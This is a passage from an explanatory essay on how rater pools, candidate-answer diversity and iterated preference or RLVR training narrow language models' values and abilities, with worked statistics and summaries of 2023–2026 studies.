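| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing | Nothing (Qwen3) |

The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how human comparisons were used in training, if they were. Commercial secrecy is an obvious explanation. Chalkidis also points to the growing use of AI feedback and developers' greater interest in reporting new capabilities.

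Academic researchers, by contrast, now report more about their annotators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that, in the research it surveyed, the share of annotation projects reporting how many people took part rose from 49.5% in 2018–2021 to 68.4% in 2022–2025. Companies can publish such details too, as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3, whose raters came from 77 countries and regions. But outsiders cannot check whether the raters for the leading chatbots were alike, so they cannot directly test the link between the rater pool and the models' behaviour.

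### Why similar raters can be wrong together

Agreement is good evidence that raters are right only if they tend to make different mistakes. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The instructions warned against invented links, but the team did not expect workers to do much fact-checking. If most people don't click the links, adding more raters will probably repeat the same mistake, and agreement will be high even though the raters are wrong.

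We can put a number on this. Call a rater's error the difference between that person's score and the correct score. For a matter of taste, the "correct" score could be the average that the model's future users would give. Suppose that errors average zero across all the people a developer might have hired, that each has variance σ² (its average squared size), and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average score of n raters then has this error variance:

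error variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Squaring the sum of the n errors gives n squares, which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average ρσ² each. Dividing the total by n² gives the formula.

With 25 raters and independent errors, the variance of their average rating is 0.04σ². With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, it is 0.328σ², about eight times as large, so the average is only as precise as one from roughly three independent raters. Hiring a thousand raters would lower the variance only to 0.301σ², because averaging cancels out individual errors but not the error the raters share.

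A mixed pool can reduce the error that raters share if different groups make different mistakes. Suppose 25 raters come equally from five groups, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3. If errors in different groups were independent, the variance of the average would be 0.088σ², compared with 0.328σ² for 25 raters from one group. If the correlation between groups were 0.28, the variance would fall only to 0.312σ². So a mixed pool helps only to the extent that people from different groups judge more differently than people from the same group.

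### Looking for group differences

Researchers can use two datasets to test whether it matters who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the answers. The participants include samples chosen to match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Every score links to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups or combine the scores in different ways. All participants spoke English, which limits how well the sample represents the world.

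In some PRISM conversations, participants could talk about anything, while in others they had to raise something controversial or related to their values. Letting participants choose what to ask makes the conversations realistic, but it also makes groups of raters harder to compare. If older people give lower scores, they may be stricter, or they may have asked about subjects that the models handle badly.

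*DICES Dataset* (2023), which Aroyo of *Truth Is a Lie* helped create, avoids that problem by having many people judge the same conversations. The larger of its two parts, as described in *SimBench* (2025), had 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India. They judged whether the last chatbot reply in 990 conversations was unsafe for any reason. In one conversation, a user says that everything is fine, and the chatbot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it. Each question received about 72 answers on average, enough to compare groups on a single conversation, and the dataset records how the votes were split rather than a single verdict.

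Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, used PRISM to test whose preferences a tuned model fits. They trained a small Llama model with DPO and measured how much more probable it made each person's preferred answer than the one they had rejected. The gap tended to be smaller for education groups that had supplied few comparisons. They found the same pattern in Community Alignment, a dataset released alongside a survey in five countries. An average over all comparisons hides this pattern because the largest groups dominate it. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the team tested on 425 examples per dataset and the smallest groups supplied only a few of those.

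*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this question, compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with people's answers. According to Chalkidis's summary, tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes, while untuned models were closer to people with lower incomes and moderate views. Chalkidis says a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues found much the same. Related work found that ChatGPT leaned towards environmentalist and left-libertarian positions, and that Llama models were closer to liberal, pro-EU positions than to conservative or Eurosceptic ones.

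The contrast with untuned models suggests that something in later training moved the opinions, but it is less clear that the raters did. InstructGPT's contractors matched the profile in education, but most were apparently not American. The researchers' guidelines, the screening of contractors against the researchers' judgments, and the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning could all have moved the opinions in the same direction. Chalkidis notes that the profile resembles that of the owners and highly skilled employees of large technology companies.

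Survey answers also don't reliably predict what a chatbot tells its users. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 25 models rate how much they agreed with statements from personality questionnaires, then asked the same models for advice. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive course more than half the time.

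### How much does a rater's background predict?

Group differences matter less if people within each group disagree almost as much as people in different groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured this in DICES and two other datasets, D3CODE and POPQUORN. They treated each judgment as a sum:

judgment = view of a broad population + shift linked to the rater's background + everything else about the rater

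No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people judging the same item, and in DICES none explained more than 1.7%. Raters agreed with one another between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and agreement was at most 3.1 percentage points higher among raters from the same group.

Background explains only a small share of the variation in these figures, but a small share can still change the result of a vote. Suppose 59% of one group and 41% of another group of the same size find a post offensive. Two people from the same group will agree 51.6% of the time, and two people from different groups 48.4%. Group membership explains only about 3% of the variation, yet majority votes in the two groups would give opposite results. The published figures are also averages over many items, so the groups may agree on most posts and differ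 sharply on a few.

Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked language models to predict the judgments. Telling the models about a rater's background hardly improved their predictions for individuals. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, went from 58.7% to 58.8% when the models also reasoned about the background. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had judged an item, which cancels individual quirks and leaves the group shifts, the squared error fell by a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

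This may explain why earlier studies found little effect of rater demographics. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues reported that demographic information did not significantly improve predictions of how individuals would rate toxic comments. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models on ratings together with the raters' profiles. Predictions improved, but mostly because the models learned how particular people rate, with little sign that they learned patterns across groups. Both studies tried to predict individuals' ratings, where group effects are hardest to see. They are still good evidence against treating one woman or one Indian rater as representative of all the others.

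Taubenfeld and colleagues come closest to testing the kind of advice people seek from chatbots. They had an AI model write dilemmas, kept the 2,262 that passed checks by human reviewers, and asked ten people from a pool of 550 to choose the better course of action in each. In one dilemma, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team is wonders whether to admit it. The researchers then counted how often each demographic group chose the action that showed a given trait, such as empathy. Men and women differed by at most two percentage points on any trait, and English and American raters by at most four. The largest gap between age groups was six points. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

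This is limited evidence of shared judgment, because two groups could disagree about every dilemma and still choose the empathetic action equally often overall, if each chose it in different cases. Most of the raters also lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the study provides little evidence about people whose cultures differ more.

The same data show that raters from a fairly narrow pool, in this case mostly American and British, can still disagree a lot. On dilemmas where the ten raters split evenly, a model asked 20 times recommended the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Even when the researchers took one answer from each of ten different models, average agreement never fell below 83%. The researchers had prompted the models to commit to one course of action, and a user might well want consistent advice. But the raters were far more divided than the models,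 so a lack of disagreement among available raters is unlikely to be the only reason the models are so uniform.

The models also did not always follow opinions that nearly everyone shared. Nine in ten raters thought the frightened manager should hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. Some of the leading models recommended the opposite of the majority view in 15% to 20% of cases where at least 80% of raters agreed. These raters did not train the models, and the people who did may have had different views or followed different instructions.

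### The largest group, poorly matched

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, June 2026) argued that recruiting more people from a group may not bring a model closer to that group's judgments. It used a dataset in which about 32 people rated how offensive each message was. When raters were grouped by age, gender and region, the largest group was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

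The researchers asked four small Llama and Qwen models to label messages, then used the probabilities each model assigned to calculate how surprising each person's label was. They summarized the spread of each person's surprise scores with three numbers. They did the same for each model, using only messages to which it gave a label that no human had chosen. They then found the quarter of raters whose numbers were closest to the model's. If background made no difference, about 25% of every group would fall in that quarter.

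When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, only 21% to 22% of the young African men did, the lowest share of any group. The highest was about 29%, for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The shortfall is about six people in a group of 169. On the dataset these men had rated, the share was 13%, 18%, 24% or 27%, depending on the model.

Lai and colleagues think the models' original training text under-represents African views, which is plausible. They also conclude that more raters from a group won't fix the mismatch. Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because they never trained the models on these men's ratings, so the size of the group in the test couldn't have affected the models. The near-identical results for different models could also come from the method, since three numbers may be too few to tell the models apart.

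### What a varied pool would change

A wider pool of raters should matter most when the same words mean different things to people with different histories or customs. In one example from Wang and colleagues, most raters did not find a post offensive, but a Japanese rater did, apparently because of the history it touched on. Without Japanese raters, the pool would have agreed more and missed the problem. A wider pool should also help with local questions, such as which year counts as the year of Malaysia's independence.

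Who the raters are should matter much less for questions with checkable answers. Raters from twenty countries can all miss a broken link if none of them clicks on it, and a programmer who runs the code is more useful than a balanced sample of people who don't. Some tastes, such as whether an answer should be long or short, vary mainly between individuals, so even a narrow pool contains both sides unless someone screens one out. A varied pool might not reduce typicality bias much either. Toxicity ratings fall somewhere in between. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, models trained on different groups' ratings differed, but only slightly.

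Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting raters as a survey organisation would: decide which population the model should serve, set quotas, then reweight groups that are still too small. This could make the result fairer without making the model's answers more varied. Suppose 80% of a minority group prefer answer B to answer A, but only 40% of everyone else do. If the group makes up a tenth of the pool, B gets 44% of the votes. If the developer raises the group's share to half, B gets 60%. Under the ideal tuning formula, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the model trained on the first pool gives A 92% of the time, and the model trained on the second gives B 98% of the time. The two answers would appear equally often only if the group made up exactly a quarter of the pool.

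## Can varied raters help if the answers they compare are alike?

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others one that simply says healing takes time. If neither candidate answer mentions faith, no rater can show a preference for one that does. A group of raters that is half believers and half atheists may then produce the same data as a group of atheists.

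If two replies are both secular but one is warm and the other curt, nearly all raters will pick the warm one. They will appear to agree because they had nothing to disagree about. If the two replies are almost identical, raters' choices will be close to random and agreement will be low. The agreement rate therefore depends on the answers as well as the raters, and similar answers can raise or lower it.

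### What 15,000 people chose

The example of the grieving user comes from a study at Meta by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. To test whether models' answers cover what people want, the team used two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

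The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with talking to one's mother or a funny wedding toast for a groom the user once dated. Each request came with four answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had picked one answer for each end of a scale and one that balanced the two, and the fourth was the model's ordinary reply.

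On the first scale, a secular-rational answer counts as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. A person's score is the average of the answers they choose, so someone who picks two traditional answers, one balanced and one secular-rational gets 0.375. The second scale works the same way, with self-expression as 1.

Twenty-one models then answered the same requests freely, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. People's scores centred on the balanced point, with many people in every corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on both scales.

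This figure probably overstates the mismatch. The researchers excluded every choice of the model's ordinary reply because that reply usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave one end of the scale two options. But people chose it often, from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Including those choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

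Leaving them out also makes each person's score less reliable. About 70% of the requests concerned these two scales, so a typical American saw 14 such requests and made only five or six choices that counted, or fewer than three per scale. Someone who picked at random three times among the three curated answers would score a third or lower 37% of the time, and two-thirds or higher equally often. Much of the spread among people could therefore be due to chance. The models' scores have less of this noise because the researchers averaged them over all the requests.

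In the survey, Zhang and colleagues found large differences within each country but strong similarities between countries, perhaps because the requests were so ordinary. For requests like these, recruiting raters from five countries instead of one may not add much disagreement along these two scales.

The models' answers, on the other hand, changed somewhat with the language. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When one small Llama model was asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, its English answer emphasized civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi answer emphasized free access, neutrality and saving time. So the models can produce at least some of the missing variety, even if they seldom do so in English.

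### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually produce candidate answers by sampling a model several times with some randomness, and each draw ignores the others. If a model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N draws is:

chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Averaged over the models, a set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. If every request had the same chance of producing a traditional answer, the 15% figure would mean that about 4% of single answers were traditional. A developer would then need to draw 23 answers for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer.

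The Meta team reached 60% with four answers by asking the model to write all four at once and make them "represent diverse values". Coverage of survival values rose to 53%. The team calls this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Like verbalized sampling, it draws on variety that the model can produce but rarely does. When a user says they are procrastinating and asks to chat, GPT-4o's four ordinary replies all begin "Of course!" and ask much the same question. With the new prompt, one reply suggests spending five minutes on the task, and another says that life isn't all about productivity.

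To test whether this matters for training, the researchers paired requests from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from Llama 3.3 given the prompt for diverse values. An AI judge played a rater who always wants the same thing, such as the most traditional of the four answers.

The researchers then tried to teach that preference to two Llama models. They used four methods: putting ten examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. Finally, the same judge compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that the model did not move towards the value. These are the results for DPO with the smaller model:

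| Value the judge wanted | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The prompt for diverse values beat both kinds of ordinary sampling in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception came when examples of survival values were put in the smaller model's prompt. Examples from the diverse-values prompt gave a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for examples from the 21 models.

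The likely reason is that when four answers express a value about equally, the judge rates them as tied and the procedure picks a winner arbitrarily, so the model learns nothing about that value from the label. Drawing answers from more models helps only a little if those models all favor the same values.

The comparison is harder to interpret for GRPO because the researchers often used a larger β with ordinary candidates, which would itself have kept those models closer to where they started. They did this because models trained on ordinary candidates tended to collapse during training, and some ended up answering "no" to almost everything. But diverse candidates still had an advantage where β was the same. In the smaller model, with β = 0.1, GRPO's win rate for traditional values was 51% with ordinary answers from Llama 3.3 and 83% with diverse ones.

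This is strong evidence that the candidate answers limit what a model can learn from its raters, because only the answers changed while the judge's taste stayed the same. The judge made mistakes, scoring 86% and 78% on the two scales against the researchers' own labels. But the same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment still shows whether the models could learn its taste.

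The study is much weaker evidence that varied candidates produce a varied model. Each model learned to favour a single value, and the team did not measure how much its answers to the same request differed. Teaching a model to sound traditional is also a different task from serving a public in which some people want that and others don't. If 60% of raters prefer a secular reply, a model tuned with a small β will still give that reply nearly every time, however good the other candidates were. The researchers also chose the two scales in advance and acknowledge that they haven't shown the same benefit for other kinds of preference.

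### The dataset and what others have found in it

The team used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Raters saw four answers at each turn of a conversation, all written to differ from one another except for one ordinary reply in the first turn.

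The instructions told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. The quality checks tested attention rather than agreement, so someone with unusual tastes could pass easily. In one type of check, a rater might see a request for a school science essay with one essay and three irrelevant answers, such as a recipe or a joke.

The raters were not a cross-section of the public. All of them needed some English, and 69% of those in India were men. The candidate answers all came from Llama 3.3, so they cover only the differences in values that this model produced. By contrast, on *compar:IA*, a French government website that Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe, members of the public compare anonymous answers from two of 104 models. They had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. The Meta experiment suggests that adding models may bring less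 variety in values than you would expect from their number.

Three later studies that used Community Alignment give only modest support for the hope that it would let models learn different people's tastes. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on different samples of its English-speaking raters. The models were much worse at predicting the choices of unfamiliar raters who had at most a secondary education. This suggests that data from better-educated raters can't simply replace theirs. However, nearly all the less-educated raters joined in a second recruitment wave, so something else about that wave may explain the gap.

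Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual tastes by fitting one preference shared by all raters and a personal adjustment for each. An existing reward model predicted 64% of unseen choices correctly. The shared preference added three percentage points, and the personal adjustments added nothing measurable, even for raters with more than 200 comparisons.

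The method could detect strong personal tastes. In a test on simulated raters with opposing preferences, it correctly predicted 91% of choices when it fitted a separate taste to each rater, and 52% when it fitted one taste to all of them. Eldagla and colleagues caution that it could miss weaker tastes, or tastes that its numerical summaries of the answers don't capture. Another possibility is that people choose mostly by a shared idea of quality, even when the candidate answers express different values. The popularity of the ordinary reply in Meta's survey would fit that explanation.

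*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to adapt a small Llama model to particular countries, then compared its answers with each country's profile in GLOBE, an international survey of managers' values. Training on Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's.

The team also built its own dataset by turning survey responses from 20 countries into about 500,000 artificial comparisons between contrasting answers. Training on these comparisons brought the model closer to the country's profile in all five countries they tested. But the five adapted models preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning. So contrasting answers and a separate model for each country were not enough to keep most of the differences. All five models started as the same Llama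 model, so part of the problem may be that training did not move them far enough from it.

### When a narrowed model writes the next candidates

Developers often repeat preference tuning in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a cycle in which the current model writes the candidate answers for each new round. If one round makes a kind of answer rarer, raters will see less of it in the next.

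The traditional answers made up about 4% of single draws. At that rate, 15% of four-answer sets contain one. If a round of tuning halves the rate to 2%, only 8% of sets will contain one, and at 1% only 4% will. *RefMix* (2026) describes the same loop, in which an answer that never appears gets no direct support from the feedback and becomes even less likely to appear next time. Drawing more candidates helps, but it uses more resources and still depends on what the current model can produce.

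The loop doesn't have to narrow a model. If most raters prefer a rare answer, they will choose it whenever it appears, and tuning will make it more common. The answers most at risk are rare ones that only a minority of raters prefer, because they usually lose when they do appear.

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) measured the loop in mathematics, without human raters. In each of six rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to every training problem. The researchers paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not, and trained the model on the pairs. The variety of its solutions fell from round to round, and fell further with 50 solutions per problem than with 10. Generating more solutions therefore did not by itself preserve variety, perhaps because it also produced more training pairs.

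Choosing the pairs for variety helped. The team kept solutions from earlier rounds, removed extreme outliers and selected solutions that differed from one another, and variety then held steady or rose. On a set of school problems, with 50 solutions per problem, the score for distinct phrases in correct solutions was 0.448, compared with 0.309 for the ordinary method, and accuracy was about the same (72.2% and 71.8%). Since the labels depended only on the final answer, the loop can evidently reduce variety even when nobody has expressed a preference for one style.

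Theory suggests that disagreement among raters can stop the loop under certain conditions. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach and colleagues (2024) studied models that developers repeatedly retrain on a selection of the models' own outputs. If a single fixed preference determines the selection, the outputs eventually collapse onto whatever scores highest. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) switched at random between two preferences and proved that the answers each one favors can survive together.

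A minority's share of the output depends on its size and on how strongly it prefers its own kind of answer. Suppose one group makes 30% of the selections, and each group prefers its own kind by 2.3 points, enough to choose it 91% of the time in a direct comparison. By the paper's formula, the smaller group's answers end up making up between 22% and 33% of the output. If each group prefers its own kind by only one point, enough to choose it 73% of the time, the formula no longer guarantees that the smaller group's answers survive. A small group with a mild preference could therefore see its answers disappear from the output even though its members vote in every round.

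These results assume that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption and lets the model's output change what users like, and therefore what they select for the next round. If real raters adapt this way, some of their later agreement could come from having used similar chatbots.

Falahati and colleagues also assume that the model produces both kinds of answer at the start, because selection can't bring back an answer that never appears. Asking the model for answers with diverse values in every round could ensure that raters still see a rare kind, but only while the model can still write it on request.

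## Does the narrowing reach what a model can do?

An ability that a tuned model never shows may be lost or just hidden. A user may be able to bring out a hidden ability with a better prompt or more attempts, but restoring a lost one takes further training.

### Counting attempts

To look for hidden abilities, researchers usually let a model try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is called pass@k:

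pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and the reference model solves each of them 10% of the time. After tuning, the model solves the first 60% of the time and the second 0.05% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, the tuned model averages about 30% and the reference model 10%, but the reference model scores higher from seven attempts onward. With 256 attempts, the reference model is almost certain to solve both problems, so it averages nearly 100%. The tuned model is almost certain to solve the first but has only a 12% chance of solving the second, so it averages about 56%.

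The tuned model can still solve the second problem, but it would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of doing so. No number of failures can prove that a probability is zero, so calling an ability "lost" usually means that the model succeeds too rarely for anyone to observe it in a practical number of attempts.

### Does reinforcement learning widen reasoning or only sharpen it?

Most of the evidence on pass@k comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the answer to a math problem or runs code against tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Since the rewards mostly come from checkable answers, these experiments can show what narrowing does to ability, but they provide no evidence about raters.

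In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

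With that many attempts, a model can guess the right number. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. Each model solved 25 of these problems. The starting model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. Programming, where guessing rarely passes every test, showed the same crossover. As in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not preserve variety. It left the single-attempt score about the same and made the score for 128 attempts much lower.

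Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce but doesn't teach them new ones. One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), argues that the training does promote correct reasoning and proposes a version of pass@k meant to capture this.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) questions the crossover itself. Of nine public models tested under the usual limits on answer length, only one passed a strict statistical test for a crossover, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing several models. The length limits also distort the comparison, because starting models tend to write more and get no credit for an unfinished answer. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model was cut off in 30.6% of its attempts and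 its trained version in 12.2%. That pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then gave four trained models 1,060 new competition problems and the longest limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The two with seven billion parameters showed no clear loss.

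The real losses came from a small number of problems. The smaller starting model had solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the models solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none, much like the invented example above. On average, the trained models solved hard problems more often than the starting model did. But on 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, they settled on a single wrong answer, often one that the starting model already tended to give.

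Training can also teach a model something new and still lower its score over many attempts, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model typically tries each training problem eight times. If its true success rate on a problem is one in eight, the chance that it would fail 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In the paper's main run, the model went through the training problems 20 times. The last 15 rounds raised its single-attempt score on two hard tests from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

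During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved. Luck could account for part of this, since a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256. Another of their experiments is more convincing. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on hard tests.

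A method based on this idea kept most of the single-attempt gain and roughly matched the starting model's pass@256 on three tests. On a fourth, a competition with 30 problems, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems. Still, the usual loss at many attempts seems avoidable.

Sharpening can also let a model solve problems it couldn't before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that a long solution works only if every step does. If a solution has 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it about once in 70,000 attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it about once in 13. The second model may know nothing more than the first, but only it can solve the problem in practice. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes evidence that models learn to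 combine skills they already had, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, October 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models in physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem, and found that most had gained few new problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit, or from being right more often on problems that the starting model sometimes solved. Problems that one model solved and the other always got wrong added a net 2.1 percentage points at most to the trained models' scores. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five held up. But the starting models already reasoned at length, so RLVR may have had less left to add.

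Studies of models' internals have mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models produce but not how they represent arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end.

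These findings suggest that RLVR mainly makes models more reliable, and that models also learn to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others. The losses are real in some small models, but they are smaller and less general than they appeared in the first crossover charts.

### Hidden or lost?

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used the game Countdown to find the point in a solution where variety disappears. The player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as (9 − 5) × 7 − 4. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew exactly which ones a model had stopped finding.

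Between an early stage of RLVR and the end, the share of problems that a model with three billion parameters solved on one attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. Over the same period, the share of all possible solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. When the researchers gave the trained model the first number and operation of a solution, such as "4 ×", its rate of completing a solution of that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

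A correct first step is a hint, so some improvement is expected. A fairer test used 28 openings that the model had found early in training but never used in 320 attempts at the end of training. Given these openings, the final model completed a solution 53% of the time and the early version 48% of the time. The final model could still complete these solutions, but it no longer began them on its own.

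The same experiment shows that pass@k can miss an ability the model still has. The final version of the model failed 33 problems that it had solved early in training, even with 2,048 attempts at each. But when the researchers inserted a workable first step into its failed attempts on nearly all of these problems, it reached a correct solution 17.6% of the time.

An ordinary user would have had trouble recovering these solutions. Asking the model for a different method raised the share of solutions it found by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Blending some of its weights with those of the earlier version raised the share from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy, but this requires access to the weights of both versions.

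Some losses extend beyond the first step. Chen Yang gave models up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to competition problems on which they had settled on a wrong answer, and the models still failed on most of them. A competition problem leaves many more chances to drift back to the wrong answer than a Countdown problem, whose solution is nearly finished after the first step or two.

A model can also lose methods without losing accuracy. In one of Zhou and Li's school problems, Henry drops five cookies and has 110 left, and the question is how many he baked last year. The starting model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. A version trained with RLVR never did so in 64 attempts, and nearly always set up an equation instead. It could still solve the problem, so the loss would matter only to someone who wanted to see the solution worked backwards, or on a problem where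 using an equation was harder.

### Preference tuning and hard problems

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that preference tuning could narrow a model's methods in the same way. They imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates. By the ideal formula, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that uses both equally, the tuned model would try coordinates in only 1.7% of its attempts, so it would nearly always fail if only coordinates work.

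The usual penalty favours text that is likely under the reference model and keeps the tuned model's answers spread out. Their remedy gives these two effects separate weights, β for the first and α for the second. The ideal solution then raises the raters' odds to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. At α = 1, a 60/40 split stays 60/40, apart from any bias in the reference model. When α equals β, the method is ordinary DPO.

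The team tuned a Mistral model with seven billion parameters in both ways and tested it on mathematics, with up to 128 attempts at each problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but the new method did best on the hardest ones when the model had many attempts. On hard school problems, it beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's final score. The team drew just 200 problems from each of two tests, so the advantage on the hard ones may be due to a few problems.

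This evidence is more relevant to preference tuning than the RLVR experiments are, because both versions of the model learned from the same comparisons and differed in how strongly training favoured the majority. It suggests that the narrowing can leave a model unable to solve some hard problems, even while it helps with easier ones. But the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and the team did not vary how much the raters agreed.

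### Random numbers and original poems

Some tasks reward unpredictability. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the untuned Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at two sizes. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people do. When they asked for a list of ten such numbers, the tuned models' lists most often contained no repeats, although a random list usually has about three.

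In a game of hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place, and an opponent who could see the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would win about 86% of rounds. The larger untuned model won 75.5%, while its tuned versions won between 31% and 53%, with the version that had only supervised fine-tuning doing best. Results were similar in rock-paper-scissors, where the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a draw than after a loss.

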